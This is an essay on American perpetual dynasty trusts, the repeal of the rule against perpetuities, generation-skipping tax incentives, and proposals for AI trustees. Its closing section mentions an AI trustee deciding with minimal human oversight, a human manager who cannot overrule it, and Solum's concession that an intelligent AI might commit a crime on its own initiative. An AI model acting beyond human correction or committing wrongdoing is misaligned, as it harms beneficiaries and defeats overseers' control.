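# Perpetual Dynasty Trusts After the Rule Against Perpetuities, and What They Show About Locking In Goals and Wealth

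## What did the rule against perpetuities forbid, and why did states abandon it?

A trust is an arrangement in which one party holds and manages property for the benefit of others or for a purpose. The settlor creates the trust, puts property into it and sets its terms. The trustee, a person or a company, holds title to the property and must manage it under those terms. The beneficiaries are entitled to benefit from the trust and can sue the trustee for breach of duty. For example, a mother might leave shares to a bank, with instructions to pay the income to her daughter for life and then to hand the shares to the daughter's children. The mother is the settlor, the bank is the trustee, and the daughter and her children are the beneficiaries.

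The instructions of a settlor, the person who creates a trust, can continue to bind the trustee after the settlor dies. Lawyers call this dead-hand control. Some of it is unavoidable, since every will involves it, and the hard question is how much to allow. For about three centuries, England and the countries that took their common law from it set the limit with the rule against perpetuities, which voids gifts that might take effect too far in the future. The rule restricted gifts to families but largely exempted charities. Since the 1980s, many US states have abolished the rule for trusts or extended its time limit so far that it hardly matters. In those states, a settlor can now create a private trust for successive generations that lasts for centuries or forever. This is called a perpetual trust, though its promoters prefer the name "dynasty trust". Few other legal devices let one person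 try to fix both a goal and the wealth to pursue it for so long. Perpetual trusts are therefore a real-world test of lock-in, the state in which a goal, an institution or a distribution of wealth becomes very unlikely to change for a very long time.

### How the rule worked

John Chipman Gray, a Harvard law professor, gave the rule its standard wording in the late nineteenth century. Under it, an interest in property is valid only if it "must vest, if at all, not later than twenty-one years" after the death of someone alive when the interest was created. An interest vests when it is certain who owns it and no condition remains to be met. Until then it is contingent. Because of the word "must", a court applying the rule in its original form would strike down a gift if any possible course of events, however far-fetched, could make it vest too late, even if it was likely to vest in time.

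Suppose a man dies leaving two children and a will that gives a fund to "my first grandchild to reach 21". No grandchild has reached that age yet. Because the man can have no more children, every grandchild will be a child of one of these two. Any grandchild who reaches 21 will do so within 21 years of that parent's death (the law adds a few months for a child still in the womb). Both parents were alive when the will took effect, so the gift cannot vest too late and is valid.

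If the age were 30 instead, the gift would be void from the start, even if the man had a healthy 29-year-old grandson who would have collected the money within the year. The man's daughter might have a baby a year after his death, and a year after that, an accident might kill the daughter, her brother and all the older grandchildren. The baby would then turn 30 about 29 years after the accident, and nobody else's lifetime guarantees that the gift will vest within the period.

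The rule limits how long interests in a trust can take to vest, but it sets no date by which the trust must end. Waggoner (2014), in *Congress Promotes Perpetual Trusts*, counts this among the rule's design flaws. The rule does limit duration indirectly, as Schanzenbach and Sitkoff (2006) explain in *Perpetuities or Taxes?*. Once the perpetuities period has run, everyone with a claim on the property is identifiable, and together they can end the trust. If they choose not to, the trustee pays out the principal when the last life interest expires.

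A lawyer could extend a trust by tying its period to the lives of twelve healthy babies, or in England to the living descendants of a monarch. The trust could then last until 21 years after the last of them died. The English Law Commission thought the longest period possible by this method was probably 125 years.

### From the Duke of Norfolk to ninety years

The rule began in 1682 with the Duke of Norfolk's Case, in which Lord Nottingham upheld the family trust before him but suggested that the law would have to stop such arrangements "when any inconvenience appears". Judges spent the next century and a half deciding where that point was. Dukeminier and Krier reconstruct the reasoning in *The Rise of the Perpetual Trust*. Land gave a family its power and status, and fathers worried about incompetent sons. A father could judge the relatives he knew, so the courts let his judgment govern for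 their lifetimes. He knew nothing about the unborn, but the judges allowed him one extension of 21 years to cover the childhood of the next generation.

The rule is usually justified on two grounds. The first was to keep land saleable by ensuring that divided claims to it were periodically reunited in one owner. This matters less now because a modern trustee can normally sell the property and reinvest the money. The second, which still applies, is that settlors have limited foresight. A settlor cannot know what the family, the law or the economy will look like in two hundred years, or how many thousands of beneficiaries there will be, and instructions written without that knowledge tend to go wrong.

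Twentieth-century lawyers hated how the rule worked, though hardly anyone attacked its purpose. W. Barton Leach, also of Harvard, mocked cases in which courts struck down sensible gifts because a woman of seventy might have another baby, or because a man might one day marry someone not yet born. From 1952 he argued that courts should wait and see whether a gift actually vested in time. Pennsylvania had already enacted a statute of that kind in 1947. Lewis Simes of Michigan replied that if the idea caught on, the common-law rule would no longer exist in any recognisable form.

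The wait-and-see approach gradually prevailed. Its most successful version was the Uniform Statutory Rule Against Perpetuities of 1986, a model law that over half the states enacted. Under it, a gift that passes the old test is valid at once, and one that fails has ninety years to vest. If it has not vested by then, a court rewrites it to match the donor's wishes as closely as possible. The drafters chose ninety years because it roughly matched the average length of the old period, and because a fixed number of years is easier to track than a list of people's lives.

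Dukeminier and Krier think it was a mistake to replace "lives in being" with ninety years. In their view, the old limit was based on the idea that people may provide for those they know, while the new one was only a number, which legislators could haggle over. Waggoner, who has a stake in the matter as the model law's chief drafter, blames Congress. The two explanations are compatible, because a numerical limit made extension easier to imagine but did not give anyone a reason to want it.

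### The states compete

Three states gave up the rule before the change attracted much attention. Idaho had done so by 1957 and Wisconsin by 1969, for reasons that are not entirely clear, though Wisconsin may never have had the rule. South Dakota followed in 1983. The record there is thin but suggestive. A vice president of a Sioux Falls bank and a local attorney testified in favour of the repeal, which was part of a wider effort to draw banking and trust business to the state.

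The rush began with Delaware in 1995. The sponsors of its bill were frank about their motive. Idaho, Wisconsin and South Dakota, they wrote, had gained "a competitive advantage over Delaware in attracting assets held in trusts". The repeal covered personal property, such as shares and bonds. Land in trust stayed under the 110-year limit that Delaware had adopted in 1986, though this matters less than it might seem, since shares in a company that owns land are themselves personal property. Bankers' associations and estate lawyers took the same argument to other capitals. By the end of 2005 twenty-one states had opened the door to perpetual trusts, on a count by Schanzenbach and Sitkoff that includes periods too long to matter in practice. Waggoner gives the position in 2014:

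| Longest period allowed | Jurisdictions in 2014 |
|---|---|
| No limit | Nineteen states and the District of Columbia. Midwest: South Dakota, Wisconsin, Illinois, Ohio, Michigan, Missouri, Nebraska. South: Delaware, Maryland, Virginia, North Carolina, Kentucky. Northeast: Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Rhode Island, New Hampshire, Maine. West: Idaho, Alaska |
| 1,000 years | Colorado, Utah, Wyoming |
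| 500 years | Arizona |
| 365 years | Nevada |
| 360 years | Alabama, Florida, Tennessee |

States have kept extending their limits on how long a trust can last. Florida raised its limit from 360 years to 1,000 for trusts created from July 2022 onward, Connecticut now allows 800 years, and Texas allows 300.

England reformed its law in the same period but kept a limit. The Perpetuities and Accumulations Act 2009 replaced a period measured by lives with a fixed term of 125 years, about as long as a skilled drafter could already have obtained. English lawyers had the same complaints about the rule as American ones, but England did not have fifty legislatures competing for trust business or a federal tax that rewarded the longest trusts.

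### The tax exemption with no end date

Before 1986 a wealthy American could avoid estate tax for a generation or more by giving each heir only a life interest. The estate tax applies to what a person can pass on at death. A daughter's right to income for life ended when she died, so no tax was due when the property went to her children. Congress ended this in 1986 with the generation-skipping transfer tax, or GST tax, which generally applies when property passes to someone two or more generations below the giver. Its rate is the top estate tax rate, which has been 40% since 2013.

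Congress also granted an exemption, at first $1 million per person. A settlor who puts the exempt amount into a trust shelters that sum and all its later growth from gift, estate and GST tax for as long as the trust lasts. Congress set no time limit on the exemption. None seemed necessary because nearly every state still had some form of the rule against perpetuities, as Congress had noted when it first legislated on generation-skipping transfers. Raymond Young, a Boston estate lawyer, had warned a House committee in 1984 that the exemption would be "an inducement to generation-skipping", but even he assumed that the trusts would end when the rule required. The tax break was therefore limited in time only while states kept the rule, and each state stood to gain business by removing that limit.

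The exemption grew from $5.34 million in 2014 to $15 million per person in 2026, because the tax code ties it to the estate tax exemption, which Congress set at that level in July 2025. A married couple can therefore put $30 million into one trust this year (Rios, 2026, *The Rockefellers Will Pay No Estate Tax Again This Generation*). Some planners stretch the exemption further by having the trust hold life insurance, which counts at a low value when it goes in and pays out a higher amount later.

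Suppose a settlor puts $15 million into an exempt trust, the fund grows at 5% a year after costs and income tax, and the trustee distributes nothing for a century. The fund grows to about 131.5 times its original size (1.05^100), or roughly $1.97 billion. If the same fortune instead passes down outside the trust and is taxed at 40% four times, about once a generation, the family keeps 60% each time. That leaves about 13% after all four taxes (0.6^4), or some $256 million. The exempt fund ends up nearly eight times as large, regardless of when in the century the four taxes fall.

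This example deliberately leaves out trustees' distributions and heirs' own exemptions, both of which would shrink the gap. But the advantage compounds with every generation the trust lasts, and states that keep the rule end that advantage after about a century.

### Did settlors want perpetuity, or the tax break?

There is no serious dispute that state legislatures abandoned the rule to attract trust business. It is harder to establish why settlors wanted perpetual trusts. Their motives matter for lock-in because wanting to govern descendants in the year 2500 is different from choosing a perpetual trust to save tax.

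The best evidence comes from a pair of studies by the law professors Robert Sitkoff and Max Schanzenbach. Banks and other institutional trustees must report the number and value of their trust accounts to federal banking regulators each year. *Jurisdictional Competition for Trust Funds* (Sitkoff and Schanzenbach 2005) used the reports for 1985 to 2003 to compare states that abolished the rule with states that kept it. On average, abolition raised a state's reported trust assets by about $6 billion and its average account size by about $200,000. In total, this implies that about $100 billion had moved to states that abolished the rule by 2003. The increase built up over roughly a decade after repeal, as one would expect if it came mostly from new trusts and only occasionally from existing trusts moving between states.

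The $100 billion is a point estimate that both undercounts and overcounts the money in perpetual trusts. It leaves out money held by private trust companies that serve a single rich family, because those companies do not report to federal agencies. It also includes a good deal of money that is not in exempt trusts, because a client who opens one with a South Dakota trustee often moves the rest of their fortune to that trustee too.

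The two authors were surprised to find that abolishing the rule attracted trust money only to states that did not tax the income of trusts from elsewhere. Those states therefore collected no income tax on the trusts they gained. The direct gains went to local banks, trust companies and lawyers, the groups that had lobbied for repeal.

In their second study, *Perpetuities or Taxes?*, Schanzenbach and Sitkoff tested whether people had wanted perpetual trusts before the GST tax existed. If so, Idaho, Wisconsin and South Dakota should have attracted unusual amounts of trust money before 1986. The study compared states using 797 state-year observations from the reports for 1969 to 1984, adjusting for income, population and year. In trust assets per person, Idaho was ahead of only three states and behind sixteen. Wisconsin was ahead of twenty-three and behind six, but the states it beat were mostly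 in the South and the Great Plains, and it did no better than neighbouring Illinois or Minnesota. Its average account size was also behind that of thirty states. In South Dakota, accounts were already growing faster than those in neighbouring states in 1980, three years before repeal, and they did not visibly jump after it. The steep rise came in the mid-1990s, once Delaware had also abandoned the rule.

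The repeals in Idaho, Wisconsin and South Dakota are weak evidence of what settlors would have done without a tax incentive. Idaho and Wisconsin taxed the income of trusts from out of state in those years, and later data show that such a tax was enough to keep the money away. South Dakota had no such tax, so it is a better test, but only three years passed between its repeal and the GST tax. After 1986, lawyers took most of a decade to act on a large tax incentive, so the lack of a response in South Dakota within three years proves little.

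Other evidence, though, also suggests that few clients were asking for perpetual trusts. Delaware held about 2% of the nation's reported trust funds in 1986, with only 0.25% of its population, and had changed its perpetuities law several times to please settlors. If clients had wanted perpetual trusts, Delaware would have been the first state to offer them, but it waited until 1995. In Scotland, which never had the rule, lawyers told the English Law Commission in the 1990s that they could name very few perpetual private trusts, and that in practice the longest trusts ran for about a hundred years.

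Joshua Tate, a legal historian, has argued the opposite, based on the websites where lawyers advertise perpetual trusts. The lawyers stress protecting money from spendthrift or unlucky heirs as well as saving tax, and Tate infers that some settlors have truly dynastic aims. He may be right, although an advertisement is better evidence of what a lawyer thinks will sell than of what a client wants. Most likely, the exemption created the market, and a minority of the settlors it attracted had real dynastic ambitions. Most perpetual trusts therefore probably began without a very definite plan for the distant future.

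### South Dakota now, and the constitutional objection

South Dakota has kept its lead. The South Dakota Division of Banking's *Division of Banking Industry Overview* (2026) counts 114 trust companies, 69 open to the public and 45 private, and charts their assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The state charges trust companies a yearly fee on all assets "under management, administration, or custody", according to the division's *Trust Companies*. A total on that basis includes ordinary trusts with an end date and accounts for which the company only holds securities, so it doesn't show how much wealth is in perpetual trusts that depend on the 1983 repeal.

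The fee is capped at $30,000 for a public company and $20,000 for a private one, so 114 companies together owe at most about $3 million a year, apart from examination costs and a separate tax on the companies' own income. As with the income tax result, most of the money does not go to the state treasury.

Some of the statutes that abolished the rule may be unconstitutional. North Carolina's constitution of 1776 declared perpetuities "contrary to the genius of a free State", in a clause that the Legal History Blog (2014) describes as the first of its kind, and other states later adopted similar bans. Horowitz and Sitkoff (2014), in *Unconstitutional Perpetual Trusts*, count nine state constitutions that forbid perpetuities, five of them in states whose legislatures have nonetheless allowed perpetual trusts. They argue that the bans were aimed at the entail, which passed land from heir to heir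 down a family line and stopped any of them from disposing of it. A perpetual trust can tie up a share portfolio in the same way, so if the constitutions ban arrangements that work like entails, they ban perpetual trusts too.

One reply is that a trust keeps no particular asset off the market if its trustee has the power to sell. The North Carolina Court of Appeals took roughly that view in 2010, in *Brown Brothers Harriman Trust Co. v. Benson*. It upheld the state's repeal of the rule because the constitution restricts unreasonable restraints on selling property but does not require interests to vest by any given date. Arizona's attorney general took the opposite view in 2018, in an opinion that does not bind courts. Ezel's *Are Arizona's 500-year wait-and-see period and the perpetual-trust exception*, a summary of that opinion, reports that it found both the state's 500-year period and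 its allowance for perpetual trusts probably unconstitutional.

Neither South Dakota nor Delaware is among the nine states, so the largest centres of the business are safe from a direct challenge. But Horowitz and Sitkoff argue that a state with such a ban may not recognise a perpetual trust even when the settlor created it in another state. On that view, if a family in one of the nine states has a South Dakota trust, the courts in its home state should refuse to enforce it.

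## Who controls a perpetual trust after its founder dies, and can the founder's wishes last?

A perpetual trust can outlast its founder by centuries, but people the founder never met will decide how to carry out the instructions. Trustees, advisers, judges and beneficiaries can all change what happens to the money. A broad wish, such as keeping a fortune in the family, is more likely to last than a detailed one, such as keeping a particular business.

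South Dakota repealed the rule against perpetuities only 43 years ago, and Delaware 31 years ago. Few if any trusts created under the new statutes have outlived the century or so that the old rule allowed, so claims about their third or fourth century are projections.

### One family over 350 years

The typical perpetual trust is discretionary, meaning the trustee decides which of the settlor's living descendants receive money, how much and when. Waggoner projects the number of beneficiaries for a settlor who has two children and four grandchildren when the trust is created, assuming that each couple has two children, generations are 25 years apart and people live to 75. Each descendant has children with someone from outside the family, so the number born doubles every generation, and three generations are alive at once. After a century, the trust has 112 beneficiaries, with 16 in the oldest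 generation, 32 in the middle one and 64 in the youngest.

| Years after the trust begins | Living beneficiaries with two children per couple | Living beneficiaries with 1.6 children per couple |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 112 | 53 |
| 150 | about 450 | about 135 |
| 250 | more than 7,000 | about 890 |
| 350 | about 114,500 | about 5,800 |

Waggoner's figures are in the middle column. The right-hand column shows the same calculation with 1.6 children per couple, close to the recent American birth rate. Family size makes a very large difference, but even 890 people are too many to settle their affairs by meeting in person.

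Marriages between relatives would also slow the growth. If two of the settlor's descendants have children together, they have two between them, whereas they would have had four if each had married outside the family. The effect is larger the earlier and more often this happens. Waggoner leaves it out for lack of data. It is probably small for most of the period, because even 114,500 people are well under a tenth of one per cent of the American population and few of them would marry each other by chance, although rich families do not choose partners at random. Longer lives would increase the number of living descendants, because four or five generations could then be alive together.

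If the number of beneficiaries doubles every 25 years, the fund must grow by about 2.8% a year, after inflation, taxes, costs and distributions, to keep the amount per person constant.

The beneficiaries also become strangers to the settlor and to each other. The settlor's genetic link to a descendant halves with each generation. By the fourteenth generation, born about 300 years after the settlor's death, it is 0.0061%, which Waggoner says is about the same as the link between any two people picked at random. If Samuel Hinckley, who died in Massachusetts in 1662, had set up a perpetual trust for his descendants, Barack Obama and George W. Bush would both be beneficiaries today.

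A trustee must treat all these people impartially, and may have to ask about their needs before deciding who gets what. Each of them can sue. Waggoner expects the cost of administration to rise as trustees hire more staff, split the trust into separate funds for each branch of the family, and face disputes over how to divide it. The trust's terms will also become outdated. Nobody drafting a trust in 1650 could have provided for children born to a surrogate, or for adopted children, since English law did not allow adoption until 1926. The trustee the settlor chose is also unlikely to survive in its original form. In 2011 alone, larger institutions bought more than a dozen American trust companies.

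### Who can change the trust

The trustee has the most power from day to day. In a discretionary trust, the trustee's judgment does much to determine how the settlor's wishes are carried out. Many trustees can also decant, which means moving the property into a new trust with different terms, usually without court approval. They must stay within the limits of their decanting power and their duties to the beneficiaries. Waggoner thinks trustees of ageing perpetual trusts are far more likely to decant than to ask a judge for help.

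A settlor who is reluctant to leave so much to a trustee can create a directed trust, in which someone else can tell the trustee what to do. For example, an adviser might choose the investments, while a protector can replace the trustee, veto payments or amend the terms. This lets the settlor put a trusted friend in charge of the trustee, but only for the friend's lifetime. Later protectors may know nothing about the settlor beyond what is in the trust document.

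The settlor can also give beneficiaries a power of appointment, which lets them move money out of the trust. It might, for example, let the senior member of each family branch give that branch's share outright to his or her own descendants. For tax reasons, the holder cannot take the money personally. Waggoner accepts that such powers would reduce the number of beneficiaries, but nobody can predict how often people will use them. Money that leaves the trust loses its GST tax exemption, and Jonathan Blattmachr, one of the lawyers behind the perpetual-trust movement, warns that getting it back in is like putting toothpaste back in the tube.

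Beneficiaries who want to end the whole trust face a harder test. In American law, the Claflin doctrine lets a court change or end a trust at their request only if they all consent and the change does not defeat a "material purpose" of the settlor. David Horton points out in a 2023 review for the online law journal Jotwell that many judges count a spendthrift clause as a material purpose. Such clauses, which are standard in trusts of this kind, stop beneficiaries from selling their interests and creditors from seizing them. Getting everyone's consent is also difficult because some beneficiaries will always be children or not yet born. Without the rule against perpetuities, there may never be a time when every beneficiary can be identified.

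A court can also change a trust's terms if circumstances arise that the settlor did not anticipate and the change would further the trust's purposes. Lawyers call this equitable deviation. When Waggoner wrote in 2014, no court had decided whether it applied to perpetual trusts.

Trustees have a financial interest in which of these changes happen, because a company that charges yearly fees earns more the longer a trust lasts. In *Trust Term Extension* (2015), law professor Reid Weisbord examines this problem in requests to lengthen trusts that settlors wrote to comply with the old rule. Sergio Pareja, reviewing the article for Jotwell, is most persuaded by the argument that extensions harm current beneficiaries. People who were due to receive the principal would get only a lifetime interest, while the trustee would keep the account. But Waggoner suggests that trustees with thousands of quarrelsome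 beneficiaries may one day lobby for the power to end the trusts that their predecessors lobbied to create.

### Who watches the trustee

The main check on a trustee is that beneficiaries can sue, which they can do only if they know the trust exists. The Uniform Trust Code, a model law for the states, includes an optional provision that requires the trustee to tell beneficiaries aged 25 or over about the trust and their right to reports, even if the settlor instructs otherwise. Some states instead allow "silent" trusts. South Dakota's trust code, for example, lets a settlor, adviser or protector restrict or remove the beneficiaries' right to information. Settlors often want this so that young heirs do not grow up expecting money. But it also means a trustee could mismanage the fund, or ignore the settlor's wishes, for decades without anyone in a position to object.

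Lawyers generally think a private trust company that serves a single family is worthwhile only for fortunes of at least $200 million. Some states regulate these companies lightly and others, according to Waggoner, don't regulate them at all. The relatives who run such a company may understand the settlor's wishes better than a bank would. But they may also be deciding on payments to themselves and their cousins, and a beneficiary who objects has to sue the family.

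Having many beneficiaries does not guarantee scrutiny either. One beneficiary among 7,000 has a small stake and may have to risk a lot of money on a claim that would mostly benefit the other 6,999. So a very large trust could face constant litigation or almost none, depending on who pays for the lawsuits and how much the beneficiaries know.

### The dead hand paradox and Pulitzer's newspaper

In *Trust Alteration and the Dead Hand Paradox* (ACTEC Law Journal, 2023), Jeffrey Pennell and Weisbord propose that the more specific a settlor's restriction is, the less durable it tends to be. They argue that writing more detailed instructions to keep later trustees from going astray therefore tends to backfire. A detailed instruction depends on more facts staying the same. When those facts change, following the instruction starts to hurt the people it was meant to help, and someone asks a court or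 trustee to change it. For example, a trust that must pay out income can make a seriously ill beneficiary ineligible for Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with little money.

Joseph Pulitzer, who died in 1911, left his newspaper shares in a trust that was to last until his two youngest sons had both died. He allowed the trustees to sell his St Louis newspaper company, but forbade them to sell stock in the company that published the New York *World* "under any circumstances whatever". He also told his sons and descendants to preserve the paper and run it "from motives higher than mere gain".

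By 1931 the trustees, Pulitzer's three sons, wanted to sell the company's three New York papers. The papers had lost an average of about $812,000 a year since 1926 and almost $2 million in 1930, and the reserves would last about three more months. Judge Foley allowed a sale (*In re the Estate of Pulitzer*). He reasoned that Pulitzer's dominant purpose must have been to give his children an income and pass the capital on intact, and that such an able businessman could not have wanted the papers to continue until the money was gone. There was a precedent from 1893, when a court authorised the sale of the *New York Times* although George Jones, a large shareholder, had forbidden his executors to sell his stock.

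This was a generous reading of a will that put the newspaper above profit. In effect, the judge ranked Pulitzer's purposes for him and put the money first. Three years later Foley (1934), in a second *In re the Estate of Pulitzer*, held that Pulitzer's plan for selected male descendants to manage the papers had lapsed because the papers were gone. "Economic necessity destroyed Mr. Pulitzer's program", he wrote. The provisions passing the remaining wealth to Pulitzer's descendants stayed in force.

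### Charities and the Buck Trust

The law allowed charitable trusts to be perpetual long before it allowed private ones to be. Dobris, in *The Death of the Rule Against Perpetuities* (2000), attributes this to the social good that charities do. Waggoner adds that perpetual charitable trusts are tolerable because a charity must benefit the public and a court can revise its purpose when that purpose becomes outdated.

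Courts can redirect a charitable trust's money under a doctrine called cy pres, from a Norman French phrase meaning "as near as possible". It applies if the original purpose has become impossible, impracticable or illegal and the donor also had a more general charitable intention, which the new purpose must fit. Milton Hershey, for instance, left his fortune and his chocolate company in trust for a school for poor white orphan boys. The school can no longer turn away children who are not white, as Lam (2019) explains in *The Invisible Hand from the Grave*, but the doctrine still keeps the money as close as possible to Hershey's original plan.

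A dispute over the estate of Beryl Buck, a widow from Marin County, California, who died in 1975, showed the limits of cy pres. *The Buck Trust* (Dale, 1987) describes it in detail. Buck left most of her estate for the needy of Marin County and for other charitable, religious or educational purposes there. Its main asset was oil shares valued at about $11.7 million for tax purposes. Shell bought the shares for $253 million in 1979, and by early 1987 the trust was worth about $450 million. Marin was then the second-wealthiest county in the United States.

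The San Francisco Foundation, which distributed the money, served Marin and four other counties. Its rules included a "variance power", which allowed it to change a donor's purposes without going to court. Buck's lawyer later testified that he would not have recommended the foundation if he had known about this power. Using it required a unanimous vote, and in January 1984 the responsible committee split four to two, with one abstention, so the foundation went to court instead. It argued that spending so much in a rich county was impracticable and inefficient when neighbouring counties needed the money more, but it did not claim that Marin had run out of charitable needs.

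The foundation gave up in July 1986 after nearly six months of trial and resigned as trustee. Other parties continued the case, so the judge still had to rule, and he refused to apply cy pres. He found that Buck had wanted the money to stay in Marin whatever it was worth. Nobody appealed, and the trust paid more than $12 million in legal fees.

Buck's restriction was very specific about place, and it survived, so Pennell and Weisbord's paradox is at most a tendency. Her trustees could always find something charitable to fund in Marin, whereas Pulitzer's could not keep publishing at a loss. Marin County and its local charities, supported by California's attorney general, also fought hard for a restriction that brought them money, while Pulitzer's trustees and adult beneficiaries all wanted to sell. This suggests that an instruction is more likely to last if it remains affordable and if living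 people profit from enforcing it. Neither case shows what happens over a long period, however, because Pulitzer's ban on a sale lasted twenty years and the judge ruled on Buck's restriction only eleven years after her death.

### Should the dead control wealth at all?

The case for dead-hand control starts from ownership. Scholars quoted on The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, describe freedom of disposition as the organising principle of American inheritance law. Lam, who rejects the argument, summarises it as saying that an owner may give property away, attach conditions to the gift and delay it. On this view, a trust for unborn descendants is a gift with conditions and a long delay. It takes nothing from the descendants, who are free to refuse it.

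Defenders also deny that dead settlors control trust property. Butler (2000), in *Long Live the Dead Hand*, argued that Washington State should repeal the rule because living trustees manage the property and courts can let them sell it even when the settlor has forbidden a sale. He objected that a fixed time limit ends harmless trusts along with harmful ones, and compared it to breaking up every company at a certain age, whereas antitrust law targets only those that threaten competition. He also attacked the old idea that settlors could sensibly judge the relatives they knew, since nobody can tell whether a baby will be good with money. This criticism of the old period is fair, but it supports a shorter limit at least as well as no limit.

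Butler's argument about obsolete instructions holds up better than his argument about concentrated wealth. He recognised that the GST exemption could let trusts grow without limit, and predicted that Congress would close the gap once states repealed the rule. Twenty-six years later, Congress has instead made the exemption much larger. Butler's defence also relies on decanting, protectors and powers of appointment. These do answer the complaint that the dead govern the living, but they do so by letting living people overrule the settlor.

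Dobris explains why so few people objected to the repeal of the rule against perpetuities. Americans had grown used to companies, charities and pension funds with no end date, they no longer much minded the rich, and the rule was too technical to hold their interest. This indifference explains the repeal but gives little reason to think it was wise.

By contrast, members of the American Law Institute, an influential body of judges, lawyers and scholars, voted unanimously in 2010 that the movement to allow perpetual trusts was "ill advised". They proposed a limit based on generations. In a trust for the settlor's descendants, the settlor's control would generally end when the last grandchild died, and a court would then modify any trust that was due to continue. Waggoner, who led the drafting, argues that beyond this point a trust increasingly serves people who are strangers to the settlor.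 Settlors could still provide for the generations they are most likely to know.

Lam goes much further and argues that the dead have no rights over wealth at all. He says the comparison with gifts assumes that ownership survives death, which is the point in dispute. If death ends ownership as a sale does, a dead person has nothing left to give. He adds that we don't let the dead vote or make business decisions, because they cannot learn how the world has changed, and he sees no relevant difference with private wealth.

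Lam's comparison with business is weaker than he suggests. Pulitzer and Hershey each extended their control over a company beyond death by putting its shares in trust. Lam can reply that the law should not have allowed that either, but then he cannot treat it as settled that control of a business ends at death.

Lam also considers harm to the dead. Many people feel that burning a manuscript a dead author hoped to publish wrongs her, because it makes her life's work pointless. Lam doubts that this is a harm, but he grants it for the sake of argument. He imagines a man whose dying wish is to publish a book on a homeopathic cure for pneumonia. The living publish it out of respect, and hundreds of readers die. If ruining a dead person's project can wrong them, Lam argues, so can carrying it out when it does damage. The living therefore have to judge which projects are good, and once they have,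 the dead person's wishes give them no further reason to carry a project out.

The last step does not follow. The pneumonia case shows only that a dead person's wish can be outweighed, not that it counts for nothing. When two uses of a fund would do about equal good, it seems reasonable to choose the one the donor asked for. But a reason that weak could not justify binding a fortune for centuries against the needs of the people then alive. Someone can accept that the dead have a modest claim on us and still want to limit how long it lasts.

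## Could AI trustees hold a trust to its founder's goals indefinitely?

When a perpetual trust drifts from its founder's wishes, people are usually the cause, so several lawyers have proposed giving the decisions to a computer program that imitates the founder. Separately, researchers who study the long-term future have argued that advanced AI could hold an institution to its goals for millions of years.

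A good AI trustee could probably apply a settlor's ordinary preferences more consistently than a succession of human trustees. But it could not stop a legislature from changing the law, and some future cases would be so unlike anything in the settlor's life that the trustee could not decide them from any record of his views.

### From the robo-trust to the settlor-trained trustee

In a paper summarised by Inequality.org's *Can Bossy Billionaires Now Boss Forever?* (2012), the legal scholar Michael Vincent described a perpetual trust managed by a computer. A descendant who wanted money would appeal to the "robo-trust". The program would use face recognition to judge whether the appeal was sincere, weigh the applicant's income, marital status, religion and life history, and decide whether to pay. Defenders of perpetual trusts, such as Butler, had relied on living trustees, but Vincent warned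 that a settlor could now do without them. He wanted Congress to bring back the rule against perpetuities. Catanzaro (2024) gives the same warning about large language models in *Algorithmic Dead Hands*, arguing that the states weakened the rule without foreseeing that software might keep carrying out a dead person's intentions.

Some estate planners saw an opportunity instead. In September 2012, Avi Kestenbaum and two co-authors published *The Virtual Clone Trustee* in Trusts & Estates, proposing a virtual copy of the client that could serve as trustee indefinitely. Blum's *Alternatives to the Virtual Clone Trustee* explains that planners would give the client personality tests, including the Rorschach inkblots and the Myers-Briggs questionnaire, and observe the client's daily behaviour. Software would then use the results to predict the client's decisions. These results would be a weak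 basis for a trustee's decisions. For example, knowing that a man was introverted and conscientious does not show whether he would have paid for a grandson's third attempt at medical school.

Stephen Murphy and David Hirsch, partners at the law firm McGuireWoods, updated the idea in 2025 for the kind of AI behind today's chatbots. *Could Artificial Intelligence Allow Settlors to Guide and Control Trusts Forever?* (Murphy 2025) describes their version, in which a program learns to respond as the settlor would from emails, texts, social media posts, journals and answers to hypothetical questions that the settlor supplies. Murphy suggests, for example, that the judges in the cases over Pulitzer's newspaper and the Buck Trust could have put their questions to such an AI.

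American law does not currently let the program be the trustee. Most states allow only individuals and certain entities, such as banks and trust companies, to serve, and software is not a legal person and cannot be sued. Murphy and Hirsch suggest making the trustee a limited liability company whose operating agreement would require its human manager to follow the program's directions. The company would presumably still have to be a kind that the state accepts as a trustee.

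Murphy presents the human manager as a safeguard against the program's errors, but the manager also has a duty to follow the program's directions and so cannot correct those errors. Letting the manager overrule the program would bring back the discretion that the settlor wanted to avoid.

The two lawyers describe several arrangements. In the most cautious, the program only advises a human trustee, like a letter of wishes that can answer questions. It could also share decisions with human co-trustees, or act as the adviser or protector in a directed trust. In the most radical, it makes most decisions itself with minimal human oversight. They conclude, in a passage that McGuireWoods quotes, that a program can be a decision-maker if lawyers structure the trust properly, but that the harder question may be whether it should be.

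Tax is another obstacle, because the estate tax can reach property that people gave away but continued to control. Murphy warns that a settlor who keeps too much control through the AI might cause the trust's assets to be taxed as part of the estate, or expose them to creditors. The danger is probably greatest while the settlor is alive and can still retrain the program. Since most perpetual trusts exist largely to save tax, few settlors would accept much tax risk.

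### Does a trustee need a conscience?

In *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences* (1992), the law professor Lawrence Solum considered whether an AI could serve as a trustee, and took seriously the objection that a program cannot exercise judgment. Suppose a settlor orders the trustee to buy Imperial Russian bonds, and a revolutionary government then repudiates them. A court would tell a human trustee to stop buying, but Solum imagined a program that kept buying because the prices were low. He thought a general-purpose AI trustee would have to cope with new situations, treat beneficiaries fairly and make sensible decisions in lawsuits, and no program in 1992 was close to doing so. Current AI models would easily detect a revolution, so this objection is much weaker than it was.

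Brown, who teaches law at Swansea University, nonetheless argues in *AI and trusteeship* (2025) that AI should be confined to operational work "no matter how advanced AI becomes". Brown relies partly on an English case in which a man left 46/80 (57.5%) of the shares in a hotel company to his wife and the rest to five other people. After the wife died, her heir asked the trustee to hand over her shares. The court refused because they would carry control of the company and so be worth more than 57.5% of the total value. The trustee had to sell the shares on the open market instead. Brown thinks such nuanced decisions are beyond current AI, but this case is a poor example because the important step is recognizing that a controlling stake sells at a premium, which a current language model can readily explain.

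Brown's argument about accountability is better. English trustees may delegate some functions, but the law assumes that the delegate is a legal person who can be held responsible for mistakes. American law may leave more room for delegating to software. *From Prudent Man to Prudent Machine*, a law review article, notes that the Uniform Prudent Investor Act, a model law on trust investments, lets trustees delegate to an "agent" without defining the word. But the act also requires the agent to exercise reasonable care, and it is hard to see how a court could hold software to that duty.

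Solum answered that an AI could carry insurance against negligence. Insurance might not cover deliberate wrongdoing, but he assumed that a program designed to administer trusts could not steal and so needed no deterrent. He conceded in a footnote that a sufficiently intelligent AI might commit a crime on its own initiative. That exception matters much more now that developers train AI systems on data instead of writing every rule the systems follow.

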